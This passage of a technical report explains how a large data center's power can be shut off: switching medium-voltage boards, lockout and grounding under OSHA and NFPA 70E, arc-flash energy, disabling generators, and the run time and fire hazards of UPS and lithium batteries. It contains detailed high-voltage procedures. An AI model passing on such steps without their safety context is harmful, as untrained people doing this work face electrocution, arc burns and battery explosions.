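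Engineers can put the board's transfer controls into manual mode before they start. Shah and colleagues say that no breaker should then operate automatically, which protects anyone standing in front of the cabinets. But manual mode affects only that board. In their example, a lower-level board makes its own transfer if the board above it is in manual mode and doesn't act, so the crew has to check the controls at every level.

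| State of the board | Incoming A | Tie | Incoming B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Closed | Open | Closed | Each line supplies half of the building |
| Line A lost, controls in automatic | Open | Closed | Closed | Line B supplies the whole building |
| Incoming A opened, tie stays open | Open | Open | Closed | Half A is dead, but the servers can draw on half B |
| Both incoming breakers opened | Open | Open | Open | No grid supply reaches the bus; batteries carry the servers and the generators start |

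The building loses the grid only in the last row, and even then the servers are still on. Where the generators connect to the medium-voltage board, the transfer controls may start them. Shah and colleagues describe a controller that detects no healthy utility line, signals the generators to start, waits for their output to settle, and then transfers the load to them. The operator therefore needs to disable the generators before anyone opens the second incoming breaker, which involves separate controls and difficulties.

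A switching plan for this board has to list every route power could take to reach it: both incoming breakers, the tie, any generator breaker and any cable from another board. It should also give the steps in order, with a reading to confirm each one. For example, after opening both incoming breakers, the engineer should see no voltage on either half of the bus. If half A still shows 13,800 volts, a source is missing from the drawing.

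The incoming cables stay live even when the bus is dead. They run from the substation to the back of the incoming breakers, so two cabinets in the row still have parts live at 13,800 volts until someone disconnects the lines upstream. Firefighters who hear that "the switchgear is off" could easily miss this.

Other sites have no tie breaker. The manufacturer S&C Electric describes a data center whose switchgear is connected in a loop, so that power can reach each unit from either direction. After a fault, the units communicate over optical fiber and restore the supply automatically. To disconnect one unit, the crew has to open the loop on both sides of it.

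There is also no standard scheme to learn in advance. According to Shah and colleagues, most industrial sites design and operate transfer controls in their own way, and a scheme that rarely operates can stop working without anyone noticing. Even a very experienced engineer from another company should therefore check the result of each step instead of assuming it. Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* notes that the insurer FM recommends that data centers write detailed procedures for isolating power.

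### From an open breaker to a safe circuit

A breaker that has been opened can close again, and its contacts may not have separated fully. Qualified workers have to rule out both before anyone touches the conductors.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule 29 CFR 1910.269, *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution*, sets out the procedure for utility-type equipment. It covers electric utilities and "equivalent installations of industrial establishments", which could include a campus with its own substation and medium-voltage network. Ordinary building wiring and standby generators come under separate OSHA rules, including the one on locking and tagging described earlier, and the crew may need to follow both sets of rules on the same night. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, makes a similar distinction for networks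 that a site owns itself. It calls the procedure for lines under 1910.269 "clearance" and the procedure in NFPA 70E "lockout/tagout".

NFPA 70E, published by the National Fire Protection Association, is the main American standard for electrical safety at work. The current edition is dated 2027. Unlike OSHA's rule, which is law, 70E is voluntary, but it gives more practical detail. Many employers outside the United States also use it.

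Under 1910.269, a crew working on the two-feed board would proceed in this order:

1. **Take charge.** One employee becomes responsible for the clearance and asks whoever controls the system to de-energize the equipment. On a campus this may be the operator's own control room, with the utility controlling the lines outside. If nobody is in charge of the system, the same employee does both jobs.
2. **Open every source.** The crew opens every switch through which a known source could supply the equipment. For the whole board, this includes the lines upstream as well as the generator connections.
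3. **Isolate, lock and tag.** The crew makes each switch inoperable, if its design allows, and hangs a tag on it saying that people are at work. With most medium-voltage breakers, workers do this by racking the breaker out. They wind it along rails until it has separated from the bus, and then lock it in that position.
4. **Disable automatic and remote closing.** The crew turns off any control that could close a switch again, and tags it at the place where people operate it. In the example, this applies to the transfer scheme and to the remote control room.
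5. **Test.** Once the person controlling the system has given clearance, a worker tests the conductors with a voltage detector.
6. **Ground.** The crew connects the conductors to the earth with heavy cables. If somebody reconnects the supply by mistake, the current should flow to ground and trip a breaker instead of passing through a worker.

The crew may consider the equipment "deenergized" only after the last step. OSHA's term is therefore stricter than it sounds, and close to what most people would call electrically safe.

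The order of steps matters most when the crew attaches the grounds. A worker first tests the bus for voltage, because clamping a grounding cable to a live bus would create a short circuit at arm's length. The worker then attaches one end of the cable to the ground connection and uses an insulated pole to attach the other end to the conductor. Removal follows the reverse order. Until the equipment is safe, OSHA's simplified table requires workers without insulation to stay at least 65 centimeters from a live 13,800-volt conductor.

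The 2027 edition of 70E addresses limits of voltage testing. Phillips (2026) explains in *2027 NFPA 70E Update* that a circuit can carry a dangerous current at a very low voltage, as in the wiring of a current transformer, a device that switchgear uses to measure current. Where a voltage test can't prove that a circuit is dead, the new edition requires another test, such as one for current. It also covers non-contact detectors for systems above 1,000 volts. Phillips notes that these detectors can show only the absence of *detectable* voltage, because they need a minimum voltage to respond.

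Some boards also have capacitors, which hold a charge after disconnection. OSHA's construction rules require workers to wait at least five minutes before short-circuiting them, according to J. J. Keller's *Special conditions* (2022). Few other steps have a time set by rule.

The clearance also determines who can turn the power back on. Under 1910.269, only the employee who requested it may release it, unless the employer transfers that responsibility to someone else. Nobody may reconnect the equipment until all crews have released their clearances and removed their grounds. These rules protect a repair crew well, but they are much weaker if the operator objects to the shutdown, because the operator is the employer and could transfer the responsibility to someone willing to release the clearance. In that case, the incident commander would need a guard on the switchgear room as well as tags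 on the breakers.

### Arc flash

The steps before grounding expose workers to arc flash. An arc can start when insulation fails, a tool falls onto a live part, or a breaker's sliding contacts fault while a worker is racking it. Engineers measure the danger as incident energy, the heat reaching each square centimeter of a worker at working distance. OSHA's *Protection From Flames and Electric Arcs*, an appendix to the same rule, puts the threshold for a burn at 1.2 to 1.5 calories per square centimeter.

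The energy depends mainly on the current, how long the arc lasts and how far away the person is. Buff and Zimmerman (2006), in *Application of Existing Technologies to Reduce Arc-Flash Hazards*, work through a case that resembles the two-feed example. Their board runs at 4,160 volts, with two utility feeds and an open tie. An arc on the bus would carry 23,600 amperes, and the worker stands 910 millimeters away. They use the 2002 edition of IEEE 1584, the standard method for these calculations, which gives:

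E = 4.184 × 11 × (t ÷ 0.2) × (610 ÷ D)^0.973

E is the energy in joules per square centimeter, t is the duration of the arc in seconds, and D is the distance in millimeters. The figure 11 depends mainly on the current. With the relay settings they start from, the arc lasts 0.77 seconds, so E comes to about 120 joules, or 29 calories. They then change only the relay settings:

| Duration of the arc | Energy at 910 mm | Distance within which bare skin could burn |
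|---|---|---|
| 0.77 s | 29 cal/cm² | 24 m |
| 0.17 s | 6.4 cal/cm² | 5.1 m |
| 0.12 s | 4.5 cal/cm² | 3.5 m |

The breaker takes five cycles in all three rows, and the relay's delay accounts for the rest of the time. *Time is Everything* (Phillips, 2025) explains that engineers delay the breakers further upstream so that only the one nearest a fault opens and as few customers as possible lose power. This helps keep a data center running, but it can also make the main board one of the more dangerous places to stand.

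A smaller current doesn't always make the arc safer. When Buff and Zimmerman reduce the current to 20,000 amperes, the relay takes longer to react, so the arc lasts 0.96 seconds and the energy rises slightly, to 125 joules. This could matter if a board is running on generators, which usually supply less current to a fault than the grid does.

Standing farther from an arc reduces the energy received, though perhaps less than people expect. According to OSHA's appendix, the energy falls roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance would cut it to a quarter. In the formula above, the exponent is close to one, so doubling the distance only about halves the energy, probably because the metal cabinet directs the heat towards the person in front. By the same formula, someone ten meters from the slowest arc would still receive about 2.8 calories, enough for a burn.

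These numbers apply only to the board in the example. Avery and Brimstein use the newer 2018 edition of IEEE 1584 on a 5,000-volt board and get 40 calories with horizontal conductors but 17 with vertical ones. Duration matters as much in the newer method. When light sensors detect the arc and the breaker clears it in 0.083 seconds, the result for horizontal conductors falls from 40 to 13.

Many relays have a maintenance setting that removes the delay while people are working nearby. With the setting on, a small fault may switch off more of the site than necessary, so a data center may be reluctant to use it in normal operation. That risk matters little when the crew is there to turn the board off anyway. Avery and Brimstein point out that somebody has to remember to switch the setting on.

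Under 1910.269, employers must provide arc-rated protective clothing above 2 calories. The clothing reduces injury but may not prevent it. According to OSHA, a person wearing some fabrics who is exposed to exactly their rated energy has a 50% chance of a burn that just reaches second degree. ABB (2004) considered anything above 40 calories unsafe even in protective clothing. Heavier suits are also hot and clumsy, and Avery and Brimstein warn that workers wearing them may take longer to finish a dangerous task.

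### Who does the switching, and from where

OSHA doesn't regard opening a breaker in sound, well-maintained, enclosed switchgear as exposure to an arc hazard unless there are signs of arcing or overheating. It always counts racking a breaker as exposure. In an orderly shutdown, isolating the breakers is therefore riskier than opening them, but after a fire in the electrical room both are dangerous.

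Firefighters lack the training for either task. Their protective clothing is designed for fires, and they can't tell from the outside which cabinets are live. Duke Energy, an American utility, warns first responders to always assume that substation equipment is live, because circuit breakers can automatically re-energize a failed circuit several times. In Britain, the National Fire Chiefs Council's *Safe system of work* says that the decision to isolate a high-voltage supply needs close consultation with the supplier.

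NERC describes a substation fire where the company and the fire department hadn't agreed on emergency access. An arc flash started the fire in a 12,000-volt breaker cabinet inside the enclosed substation. Four technicians got out safely, but they wrongly believed that the alarm had already called the fire department, and it was unclear which of them was in charge. The company had trained the firefighters but didn't know that they would not go in without an escort. The card reader at the door had a dead backup battery, and the fire department forced its way in before someone from the head office arrived with a key.

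NERC concludes that firefighters should enter a substation only with an escort, preferably one who can both explain the hazards and do the switching. NERC also suggests that the escort wear a distinctively colored hard hat, and that firefighters learn to take technical direction only from the person wearing it.

The operator's own staff may not be ready either. Under 1910.269, workers need retraining before they use safety practices that they don't normally use on the job, and OSHA applies this to tasks they perform less than once a year. Engineers at a data center regularly take single breakers out of service for maintenance, but they may never have turned off a whole board, since their job is to keep the power on. An annual drill, on paper or on a board that is already out of service, would help keep them prepared. According to Phillips, the 2027 edition of 70E makes clear that a person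 can be qualified for some tasks and not for others, so a general job title is a poor guide to who can do the switching.

The new edition requires a second person to be present when a worker is at risk from justified work on live equipment, according to NFPA (2026). This requirement may well apply to workers testing a board that could still be live, so a site with only one electrical specialist on call should plan for two.

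An engineer can open the breakers from a control room or from a panel outside the switchgear room, so nobody has to stand in front of the board for this first step. Shah and colleagues recommend that the opening command work whether the transfer controls are in automatic or manual mode. In the second of NERC's cases, a 230,000-volt transformer was on fire in the middle of a city, and the utility's control center de-energized the whole station by remote switching. It also had to turn off a line that passed over the transformer but didn't connect to the station.

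Remote racking devices also let a worker withdraw a breaker from farther away. PowerStudies' *Arc Flash Energy Mitigation Techniques* (2015) recommends these and remote switch operators for the extra distance. But somebody still has to go to the equipment to lock, test and ground it. Before they do, the crew has to disable the remote control that opened the breaker, because the same control could close it.

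### Seconds to open, about an hour to prove safe

Published sources give precise operating times for the machines but almost none for the steps people carry out. OSHA's rule sets the order of those steps but not how long they should take.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker opens | 0.05–0.08 s | Avery and Brimstein |
| Transfer controls wait before moving the load | 0.02–0.5 s at the main board, 1–1.5 s further down | Shah and colleagues |
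| Wait before short-circuiting capacitors, if there are any | At least 5 min | J. J. Keller |
| Read the plan and brief the crew | 10 min | Estimate |
| Set the controls and open three breakers, checking each step | 5 min | Estimate |
| Rack out, lock and tag three breakers | 15–30 min | Estimate |
| Test both halves of the bus | 10 min | Estimate |
| Attach grounds | 10–20 min | Estimate |

By these estimates, two qualified people at the board with a written plan could disconnect the grid supply from the bus in about 15 minutes, most of it spent making sure they open the right breakers. If it were urgent, they could shorten the briefing and finish in five or ten. Making the bus electrically safe would take 50 to 75 minutes in total. These times exclude getting to the room and stopping the generators, and the 50 to 75 minutes assumes that the utility opens the upstream lines in the meantime.

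These estimates apply to an undamaged board with tools and grounding cables close by. If there is a fire in the switchgear room, the job could take as long as the four hours engineers needed at North Hyde. An operator could replace the estimates with measured times by timing the work during planned maintenance, when its engineers already isolate and ground parts of the same board.

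## Stopping generators, on-site power plants and batteries

When a data center loses grid power, it runs on equipment at the site. At most large sites, batteries power the servers for the first few seconds or minutes, then diesel generators take over. Some new AI campuses have their own power plants. The diesel generators are often the main obstacle to a quick shutdown, because a large site has dozens of them and they start automatically.

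### The first 15 seconds

DayZen LLC's *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility (NTBGF) SPPE Application* (2025), a filing with California's energy regulator, describes the sequence for a planned 97.3-megawatt data center in San José. The site would have eight data halls in two buildings. Each hall needs up to 12 megawatts, of which 9 go to the servers and most of the rest to cooling. Five chains of equipment supply each hall, and each chain has its own 3-megawatt generator and 2-megawatt UPS.

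When the grid voltage disappears, every chain goes through the same steps:

1. The UPS draws on its battery, so the servers stay on.
2. A controller sends the generator a start signal, and the breaker on the grid side opens.
3. After about ten seconds, the generator reaches the right voltage and frequency.
4. The controller closes the generator's breaker. An interlock prevents this breaker and the grid breaker from being closed at the same time.

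The whole transfer is designed to take about 15 seconds at a site that has not been built yet. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give about 60 seconds for a typical start. In either case, the generators will already be running when a crew that waits for the grid to go off reaches them.

In San José, each generator supplies only its own chain. Where several generators feed one medium-voltage board, as in the Google design, they also have to synchronize. Typically the first to reach full voltage connects to the dead board. Each of the others then has to match the board's voltage, frequency and timing before its breaker closes, because a generator that joins out of step can cause a damaging surge of current. Automatic controls carry out these steps.

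### Disable the generators, then cut the grid

Before anyone disconnects the grid supply, the operator should prevent the generators from starting, as OVH's staff did at Strasbourg. Switching a standby generator's controls to "off" while the grid is still on interrupts nothing. Once the grid supply is disconnected, the servers run only on the batteries and stop when those run out.

The crew gains very little by cutting utility power first and stopping the generator later. The 15-second transfer to the generator uses about 5% of a five-minute battery, and the generator then powers the servers and recharges the battery. If someone stops the generator an hour later, the battery is close to full, and the crew has had to work among running engines.

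Whoever coordinates the shutdown should therefore ask the utility to wait until the operator has confirmed that every generator is disabled. In a fire this may be too slow, since the grid could be feeding the fault that is burning. The commander can then have the operator start with the burning building, disabling its generators and then disconnecting it, while others deal with the rest of the site. If even that would take too long, it may be right to cut grid power immediately and accept that the generators will start.

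Generators can start for reasons other than a loss of grid voltage. Neal and colleagues warn that data centers often rotate the work among their generators, so a unit can start at any time beside a firefighter who thinks it is off. Operators also run them for tests. A typical data center in Oregon runs its generators for 30 minutes every two weeks, according to *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026), a presentation by the state's environmental regulator.

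Damage can also start a generator. In draft revisions to the emergency power standard NFPA 110, NFPA (2022) proposed that a broken, disconnected or shorted start wire should start the generator if people's lives depend on the system. This makes sense in a hospital, but it means fire damage to a control cable could start an engine. The standard doesn't cover "optional standby" systems, which protect a business rather than lives. Many data center generators are of this kind, but crews can't tell from the outside which ones are.

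The commander may also want to leave some generators running for a while. The San José design has two smaller generators, of 1.75 megawatts each, for the offices and the buildings' safety systems. Depending on the site, such generators may supply the fire alarms, elevators or fire pumps. The operator should identify them in the pre-incident plan so that the crew can stop them last.

### Why stopping one may change nothing

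At full load, a San José hall draws 12 megawatts from five generators, each supplying 2.4 megawatts, or 80% of its rating. If one stops, the other four can carry the full load at 3 megawatts each. Every server has two power cords connected to different chains, so if one chain loses power, the server draws all its power through the other cord.

Stopping a second generator should cause an overload at full load, because the remaining three can supply only 9 megawatts. DayZen LLC warns that an overload could trip the protective devices and cut power to servers. But a hall may draw much less than its maximum, especially before tenants have installed all their equipment.

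Suppose a hall with five generators draws 7.2 megawatts, and the operator has spread the servers evenly over the ten possible pairs of chains. If two generators stop and their batteries run out, only the tenth of the servers connected to those two chains lose power. The other three generators keep the remaining 90% running and carry about 2.2 megawatts each, well below their limit.

The number of stopped generators is therefore a poor measure of progress. Someone should also watch the load in each hall, and the crew should stop all of one hall's generators before starting on the next.

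### Off switches, emergency stops and fuel valves

Generator controls normally have a switch with three positions: run, off and automatic. A standby generator is left in automatic so that it starts when it receives a signal. Switching it to off stops the engine if it is running and keeps it from starting if the grid fails. This is the best way to disable a generator when the operator cooperates, because the operator's staff know the controls and can shut down a running engine properly, usually after a few minutes at no load to cool it.

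Under NFPA's draft text, an alarm goes off at a remote station when a generator's switch isn't in automatic. At a site with this feature, the control room can count how many generators the crew has disabled and notice if someone switches one back.

An emergency stop is quicker. The 2023 National Electrical Code, reproduced in Leviton's *445.19(B)(C) Emergency Shutdown of Generator Prime Mover*, requires an emergency stop switch for every generator above 15 kilowatts, except at small homes, which have their own rule. The switch must be outside the generator's room or enclosure, easy to reach, and labeled "Generator Emergency Shutdown". This requirement also covers optional standby systems. Older sites may not have the switch, since states adopt each edition of the code at different times and rarely apply it to existing equipment.

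*Understanding NEC 445.19*, an explanation on a forum for building officials, adds that the stop must disable every circuit that could start the engine, and that the engine must stay off until a person resets the switch mechanically. An emergency stop therefore protects against an automatic restart, but an employee can still reset it. If the operator objects to the shutdown, the generators need a guard, as the switchgear room does.

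The switch belongs outside so that nobody has to enter a dangerous generator room to turn off engines that are still running. EC&M's *Remote Manual Stop Stations in Emergency Power Supply Systems* describes a room with several generators in which unburned diesel ignited in an exhaust silencer and blew it apart.

The code requires a stop for each generator but no single switch for all of them. At the San José site, a crew might have to operate 42 stops. The forum explanation recommends grouping the shutdown devices, but the code doesn't require it. Local rules can go further, as in Ankeny, Iowa, where the fire code, published in American Legal Publishing's *Section 1203.7 Addition*, requires an additional generator shutdown switch at an approved location. Fire officials could use a rule like this to have all of a building's switches put in one place, where the crew can reach them without walking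 past the engines.

Stopping a generator's engine doesn't make its cables safe. If several generators share a board, the others keep it live, and its voltage can reach the stopped generator's terminals. For this reason, the code doesn't accept an emergency stop as the disconnecting means for generators that run in parallel. Leviton's *445.18(A)(B) Generator Disconnect* gives the separate rule for the disconnect, which must open all the ungrounded conductors at once and be lockable in the open position. The disconnect may be behind a panel inside the generator, so this is work for an electrician.

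The crew can also shut off the fuel. According to UFGS, an older US military construction specification, the standard for stationary engines requires a remote fuel shutoff on engines of 100 horsepower or more. Neal and colleagues describe a large data center where one valve isolated the fuel tank from the generator. These valves are most useful when fuel is leaking or burning. They stop an engine slowly, because it can keep running on the fuel already in the pipes or in a small tank beside it. The San José generators would each have a tank of up to 6,500 gallons inside the enclosure, so no central valve could cut off fuel to all of them.

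An engineer who has the keys and knows the site might take a minute to disable and check each generator, though this is an estimate because none of these codes gives a time. In San José the enclosures would be about 4 meters wide and 4 meters apart, so one building's 21 generators could stretch over 160 meters in a single row. One person could disable them in about 25 minutes, and two people starting at opposite ends would need half that.

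### How many generators, and how much fuel

Permits and official filings give reliable generator counts because regulators treat each engine as a source of air pollution. According to a California State Assembly analysis, data centers whose backup plants the state has exempted from power plant licensing typically have 30 to 50 diesel generators of 2 to 4 megawatts each.

The San José project was still under review in July 2026, when the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2026) confirmed its 42 generators and 234,000 gallons of fuel. The commission is also reviewing a site at Inyokern, in the Mojave Desert. CEQAnet's *Vernon Backup Generating Facility* lists a third site, near Los Angeles, and Development Docket (2026), a website that follows planning applications, reports one at Port Washington, Wisconsin. Among existing sites, Georgia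 EPD's *Air Quality Permit* covers two data centers at Suwanee, and the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Response to Comments* (2026) covers a campus at Quincy.

| Site | Diesel generators | Backup power | Fuel on site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthTown, San José, California | 42 | 97.3 MW | More than 24 hours at full demand | Planned |
| RB Inyokern, California | 40 | 99 MW | 72 hours at full design load | Planned |
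| Vernon, California | 40 | 99 MW | Not given | Planned |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 45 | 87 MW | Not given | Permit application |
| Suwanee, Georgia | 45 | Not given | Not given | Existing |
| Intergate Quincy, Washington | 96, with 13 more proposed | Not given | Not given | Existing permits |

Loyd counts 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts at 39 Oregon campuses, an average of about 64 generators and 162 megawatts per campus. The largest sites are well above this average. Ehrlich (2026), in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality*, found that Amazon's 14 data centers in one part of the state have about 3,700 megawatts of diesel backup, which would be more than 100 generators of average Oregon size at each. A one-gigawatt campus backed entirely by generators of that size would need about 400, not counting spares.

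The generators could run on stored fuel for at least a day at either of the two sites that state a figure, and for three days at Inyokern. The fuel would last longer at lower loads, and the operator can order more. The San José site would receive diesel in tankers of up to 17,500 gallons. If its tanks hold just over 24 hours of fuel at full demand, a tanker of that size would add nearly two hours. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, but the generators could still run until the stored fuel ran out.

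Operators have recent practice in running on generators. Ehrlich reports that in the first seven months of 2026, the US government issued five emergency orders that let data centers leave the grid and run on their generators for several days. The orders set aside local pollution limits. Oregon normally limits each campus to around 700,000 gallons of generator fuel a year, but a state official told Ehrlich that the regulator wouldn't prevent data centers from exceeding that in a long emergency.

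### Campuses with their own power plants

Some campuses generate their own electricity all the time. Omelchuck, a former data center industry executive, told an Oregon advisory committee that the largest AI campuses can need more power than the local grid can supply (Omelchuck (2026), in *Data Center Overview*). Their developers therefore look for places that will quickly permit private power plants.

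The developers of Project Jupiter, an AI campus under development in New Mexico, say they will build a microgrid (a small private network with its own generation) "to independently power the site", as quoted in a talk on energy storage by Gerber (2026). If the campus has no connection to the public grid, the utility cannot cut its power.

Other sites combine several power sources. In July 2025, local officials permitted 15 gas turbines at xAI's first data center in Memphis, which also had a grid connection and a large battery plant. Permits may not cover every turbine on a site, though. Development Docket reports that the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI in April 2026 over turbines that they say it ran without permits at its second site, Colossus 2. If they are right, a fire service that relied on the permit file would have missed those turbines, so somebody should check the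 plan against the site.

A private plant can be easier to stop than hundreds of diesel generators. It has a control room with operators on duty, and its output usually reaches the data halls through a few large breakers. Opening those breakers disconnects every turbine from the servers at once. If a separate company runs the plant, its staff might also obey an official order that the data center's owner is contesting. But a plant without a grid connection needs spare turbines for reliability, so the servers may again keep running if only one turbine is stopped. The data halls may also have diesel generators that start when the plant's power stops.

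Turbines take longer to stop than diesel engines. In an emergency stop, the fuel valves close and the generator's breaker opens within about a second, but the heavy rotor keeps turning for many minutes, and its bearings need oil the whole time. The crew should let the plant's operators keep the oil pumps powered until the operators confirm that the pumps are no longer needed. Cutting that power too early could wreck the turbine and perhaps start an oil fire.

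Responders may also be able to stop a gas-fired plant from outside the fence, because most of its fuel comes by pipeline. The gas company can close a valve, much as a utility opens a breaker. It needs to know whether other customers share the pipe and whether the plant can switch to diesel stored on the site. PG&E took a median of 82 minutes to stop the flow from damaged gas mains. Shutting off a plant's gas would probably take less time, because closing an intact valve requires no digging. There is no public record of how long it takes at a data center.

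Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can also power data centers. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved contracts for fuel cells at Amazon and Cologix data centers near Columbus. Draft NFPA requirements (2020) call for at least one remote emergency stop for each fuel cell system, outside its room or enclosure and marked with the system it controls. The draft allows only qualified persons access to the stop, so a fire crew may need the operator's help to reach it.

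According to the same draft, fuel cells take from seconds to hours to reach full power, and the hottest types typically run continuously because they start so slowly. Once stopped, these types can't restart within a minute as a diesel generator can. This makes a shutdown easier to maintain but operators more reluctant to begin the shutdown.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the grid at its Fairwater site near Atlanta is reliable enough for the company to do without on-site generation and UPS systems for its GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI computing. Cutting the grid supply could therefore stop most of the computing there almost immediately, unless the energy storage that smooths out swings in the site's demand can also carry the GPUs through an outage. Microsoft doesn't say whether it can. Other equipment may stay live, because only the GPUs go without backup.

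A large AI campus could therefore be the easiest kind of data center to turn off or one of the hardest, depending on what its owner thought of the local grid.

### How long the batteries last

With the grid and the generators off, the remaining time depends on the batteries:

running time = usable energy ÷ load

The five UPS systems behind one San José hall can together supply 10 megawatts for at least five minutes, so their batteries hold 10 × 5/60 = 0.83 megawatt-hours. If the servers draw 4 megawatts, the batteries last 0.83 ÷ 4 = 0.21 hours, or about 12.5 minutes. The true time would probably be a little longer, because batteries, especially lead-acid ones, usually deliver somewhat more energy when they discharge slowly.

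Batteries also lose capacity with age, and DayZen LLC's five-minute figure is for a battery at the end of its expected ten-year life. Operators commonly replace a battery when it has fallen to 80% of its original capacity. If the five-minute figure assumes that level, a new set would hold about 1.04 megawatt-hours.

| Server load in the hall | Old batteries | New batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 9 MW (maximum) | 5.6 min | 6.9 min |
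| 6 MW | 8.3 min | 10.4 min |
| 4 MW | 12.5 min | 15.6 min |
| 2 MW | 25 min | 31 min |

The same batteries could therefore run for between six minutes and half an hour, depending on the load. Ehrlich cites a figure of about ten minutes for large data centers from the consultancy Uptime Institute, and the utility at Strasbourg estimated about 20 minutes.

If an AI training job fails during the outage because part of the network has lost power, thousands of servers may go idle and draw much less power, which makes their batteries last longer. But overheating could shut down densely packed servers well before their batteries are empty, because cooling equipment often has no battery backup. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, for example, a single rack uses about 140 kilowatts.

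Rack-mounted batteries make the estimate even harder. Gerber writes that data centers now keep batteries outdoors, in UPS rooms, and in or beside the racks. A 5-kilowatt-hour battery can run a rack for three minutes at 100 kilowatts, or for 15 minutes if the rack is idling at 20 kilowatts. Neighboring racks can therefore go off at quite different times, and the hall isn't off until the last one stops. ASIS International notes that one data center may contain millions of lithium-ion cells, so nobody can check them one by one.

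Outdoor battery plants can supply power for hours. A 400-megawatt-hour plant could run a 50-megawatt building for eight hours if the operator has designed the plant to work without the grid. Waiting for it to run down isn't practical, so the operator has to disconnect it. Fire services may struggle to find out how to do this. Obrien (2026), speaking for a Michigan fire authority, says that information about a battery plant's capacity, disconnect locations and emergency contacts is hard to obtain.

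The operator's engineers can also stop the servers at once, without waiting for the UPS batteries to drain, by turning off the UPS output or by pressing the emergency power off button if it covers the hall. Rack batteries may need a separate command because they are on the server side of the UPS. Batteries switched off early are still nearly full, so this fastest way to stop the computing also leaves the most stored energy in the room for whoever has to work there afterwards.

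### Batteries that are off but not safe

A battery that has stopped feeding the servers can still be dangerous to touch. The SRFECC, which dispatches fire crews around Sacramento, tells them that shutting off power to a battery system doesn't de-energize the battery and a risk of electrocution may remain.

Even a run-down UPS battery can easily kill someone. A UPS stops drawing on its battery at a set voltage, because discharging the cells further would damage them. In the San José design that limit is 1.67 volts per cell, which is typical for lead-acid batteries, although the application describes the batteries as lithium. At that limit, a string of 240 lead-acid cells with a nominal voltage of 480 volts still measures about 400 volts.

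To make an intact battery safe, technicians first open and lock its breaker, which protects people working on the UPS but leaves the battery's own terminals live. They can then separate the string into low-voltage sections, or discharge it into a load bank, a set of large resistors that turns the energy into heat. A 500-kilowatt load bank would need about 100 minutes to absorb the 0.83 megawatt-hours behind one hall. Capacitors in the UPS can also hold a charge, so workers have to wait and test before they reach inside.

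These methods depend on working connections. Fire, water or a collision can break the cables inside a battery, blow its fuses or disable its electronics while leaving some cells charged. Charge that can't be removed by normal means is called stranded energy. If a tenth of the battery energy behind a San José hall were stranded, it would amount to 83 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a large electric car holds.

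If a fuse has blown in the middle of a battery string, a meter at the terminals can read zero even though the cells on both sides are full. Specialists have to open the battery and test and remove it module by module, which can take days, and damaged lithium cells can catch fire during the work. This doesn't delay a government that only wants the computing to stop, but firefighters who have to enter the room can't ignore the remaining charge.

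## Firefighting near lithium batteries and live equipment

A damaged lithium battery can catch fire on its own, sometimes hours or days after a crew thought it had dealt with the battery. Turning off the building's power doesn't prevent this, because the battery supplies its own heat and fuel. A fire in one battery room can therefore keep responders away from nearby equipment while they are trying to shut the site down.

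### Thermal runaway

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin plastic film between them, soaked in a flammable liquid. In thermal runaway, the cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat, and the process spreads:

1. A fault or an outside source heats one cell. According to Bizo (2026), in *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks*, a review for the consultancy Uptime Institute, the trigger is typically electrical, though rough handling during transport or installation may have weakened the cell earlier.
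2. The materials inside begin to react with each other. These reactions give off heat, which makes them go faster.
3. The plastic film melts and the electrodes touch, so the cell's stored charge also turns into heat.
4. Pressure forces the cell open, and hot, flammable gas escapes. It may ignite immediately or collect in the room.
5. The heat sets off the neighboring cells, then the next module, and eventually the next cabinet.

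Opening the battery's breaker can help at the first step, for example by stopping a charger that is overcharging the cells. By the third step it makes almost no difference, because the current is flowing inside the cell, where the breaker can't interrupt it.

The type of cell affects how fast a lithium battery fails. Bizo writes that cells with a nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) electrode are more likely to go into thermal runaway and burn hotter and faster. They also release their own oxygen, so a crew can't smother the fire. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells don't release oxygen and usually fail more slowly, but they can still release flammable gas.

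Thermal runaway is rare in any single cell. ASIS International gives typical failure rates of one in a million to one in ten million, but doesn't state the period. At those rates, a site with two million cells could expect between 0.2 and 2 failures over that period.

A shutdown might slightly raise that risk. Bizo warns that cells can overheat during a deep, high-power discharge, such as when they power all the servers through a grid disturbance. If the operator disables the generators and the utility then disconnects the site from the grid, all its UPS batteries discharge this way at the same time. The operator can avoid most of this by shutting down the servers first, if there is time.

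### Toxic and explosive gas

The escaping gas contains hydrogen, carbon monoxide, methane and other hydrocarbons, according to the draft *Data Centre Design Guideline* (2026) from Fire Rescue Victoria in Australia. Sacramento Regional Fire Departments' procedure *Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) also lists hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic, and fine particles of metals such as nickel and cobalt. Everyone near the battery needs full protective clothing and breathing apparatus.

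White smoke and popping noises are common early signs of lithium battery failure. The International Association of Fire Chiefs warned in a 2022 bulletin that the smoke is most likely flammable and could ignite at any time. Flames burn off the gas as the cells release it. If a crew or an automatic system puts out the flames without cooling the cells, they can keep producing gas, which can build up and explode.

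This probably happened in Surprise, Arizona, on April 19, 2019, when a battery container owned by the local electric utility exploded. The container held 2.16 megawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries, about two and a half times the battery capacity for one hall in the San José design. UL's fire research institute, FSRI, investigated the explosion and published its findings in *Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion* (2020).

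A smoke detector in the container went off at about 4:55 p.m., and an automatic system filled the container with extinguishing gas. A hazardous materials team arrived at about 6:28 and saw white vapor drifting out along the ground. The team circled the container several times with gas meters and thermal cameras and found dangerous levels of carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide each time.

The vapor stopped at about 7:50. The team took new readings near the container and found that both gases had fallen to an acceptable level. They opened the door at about 8:01, and the container exploded three minutes later.

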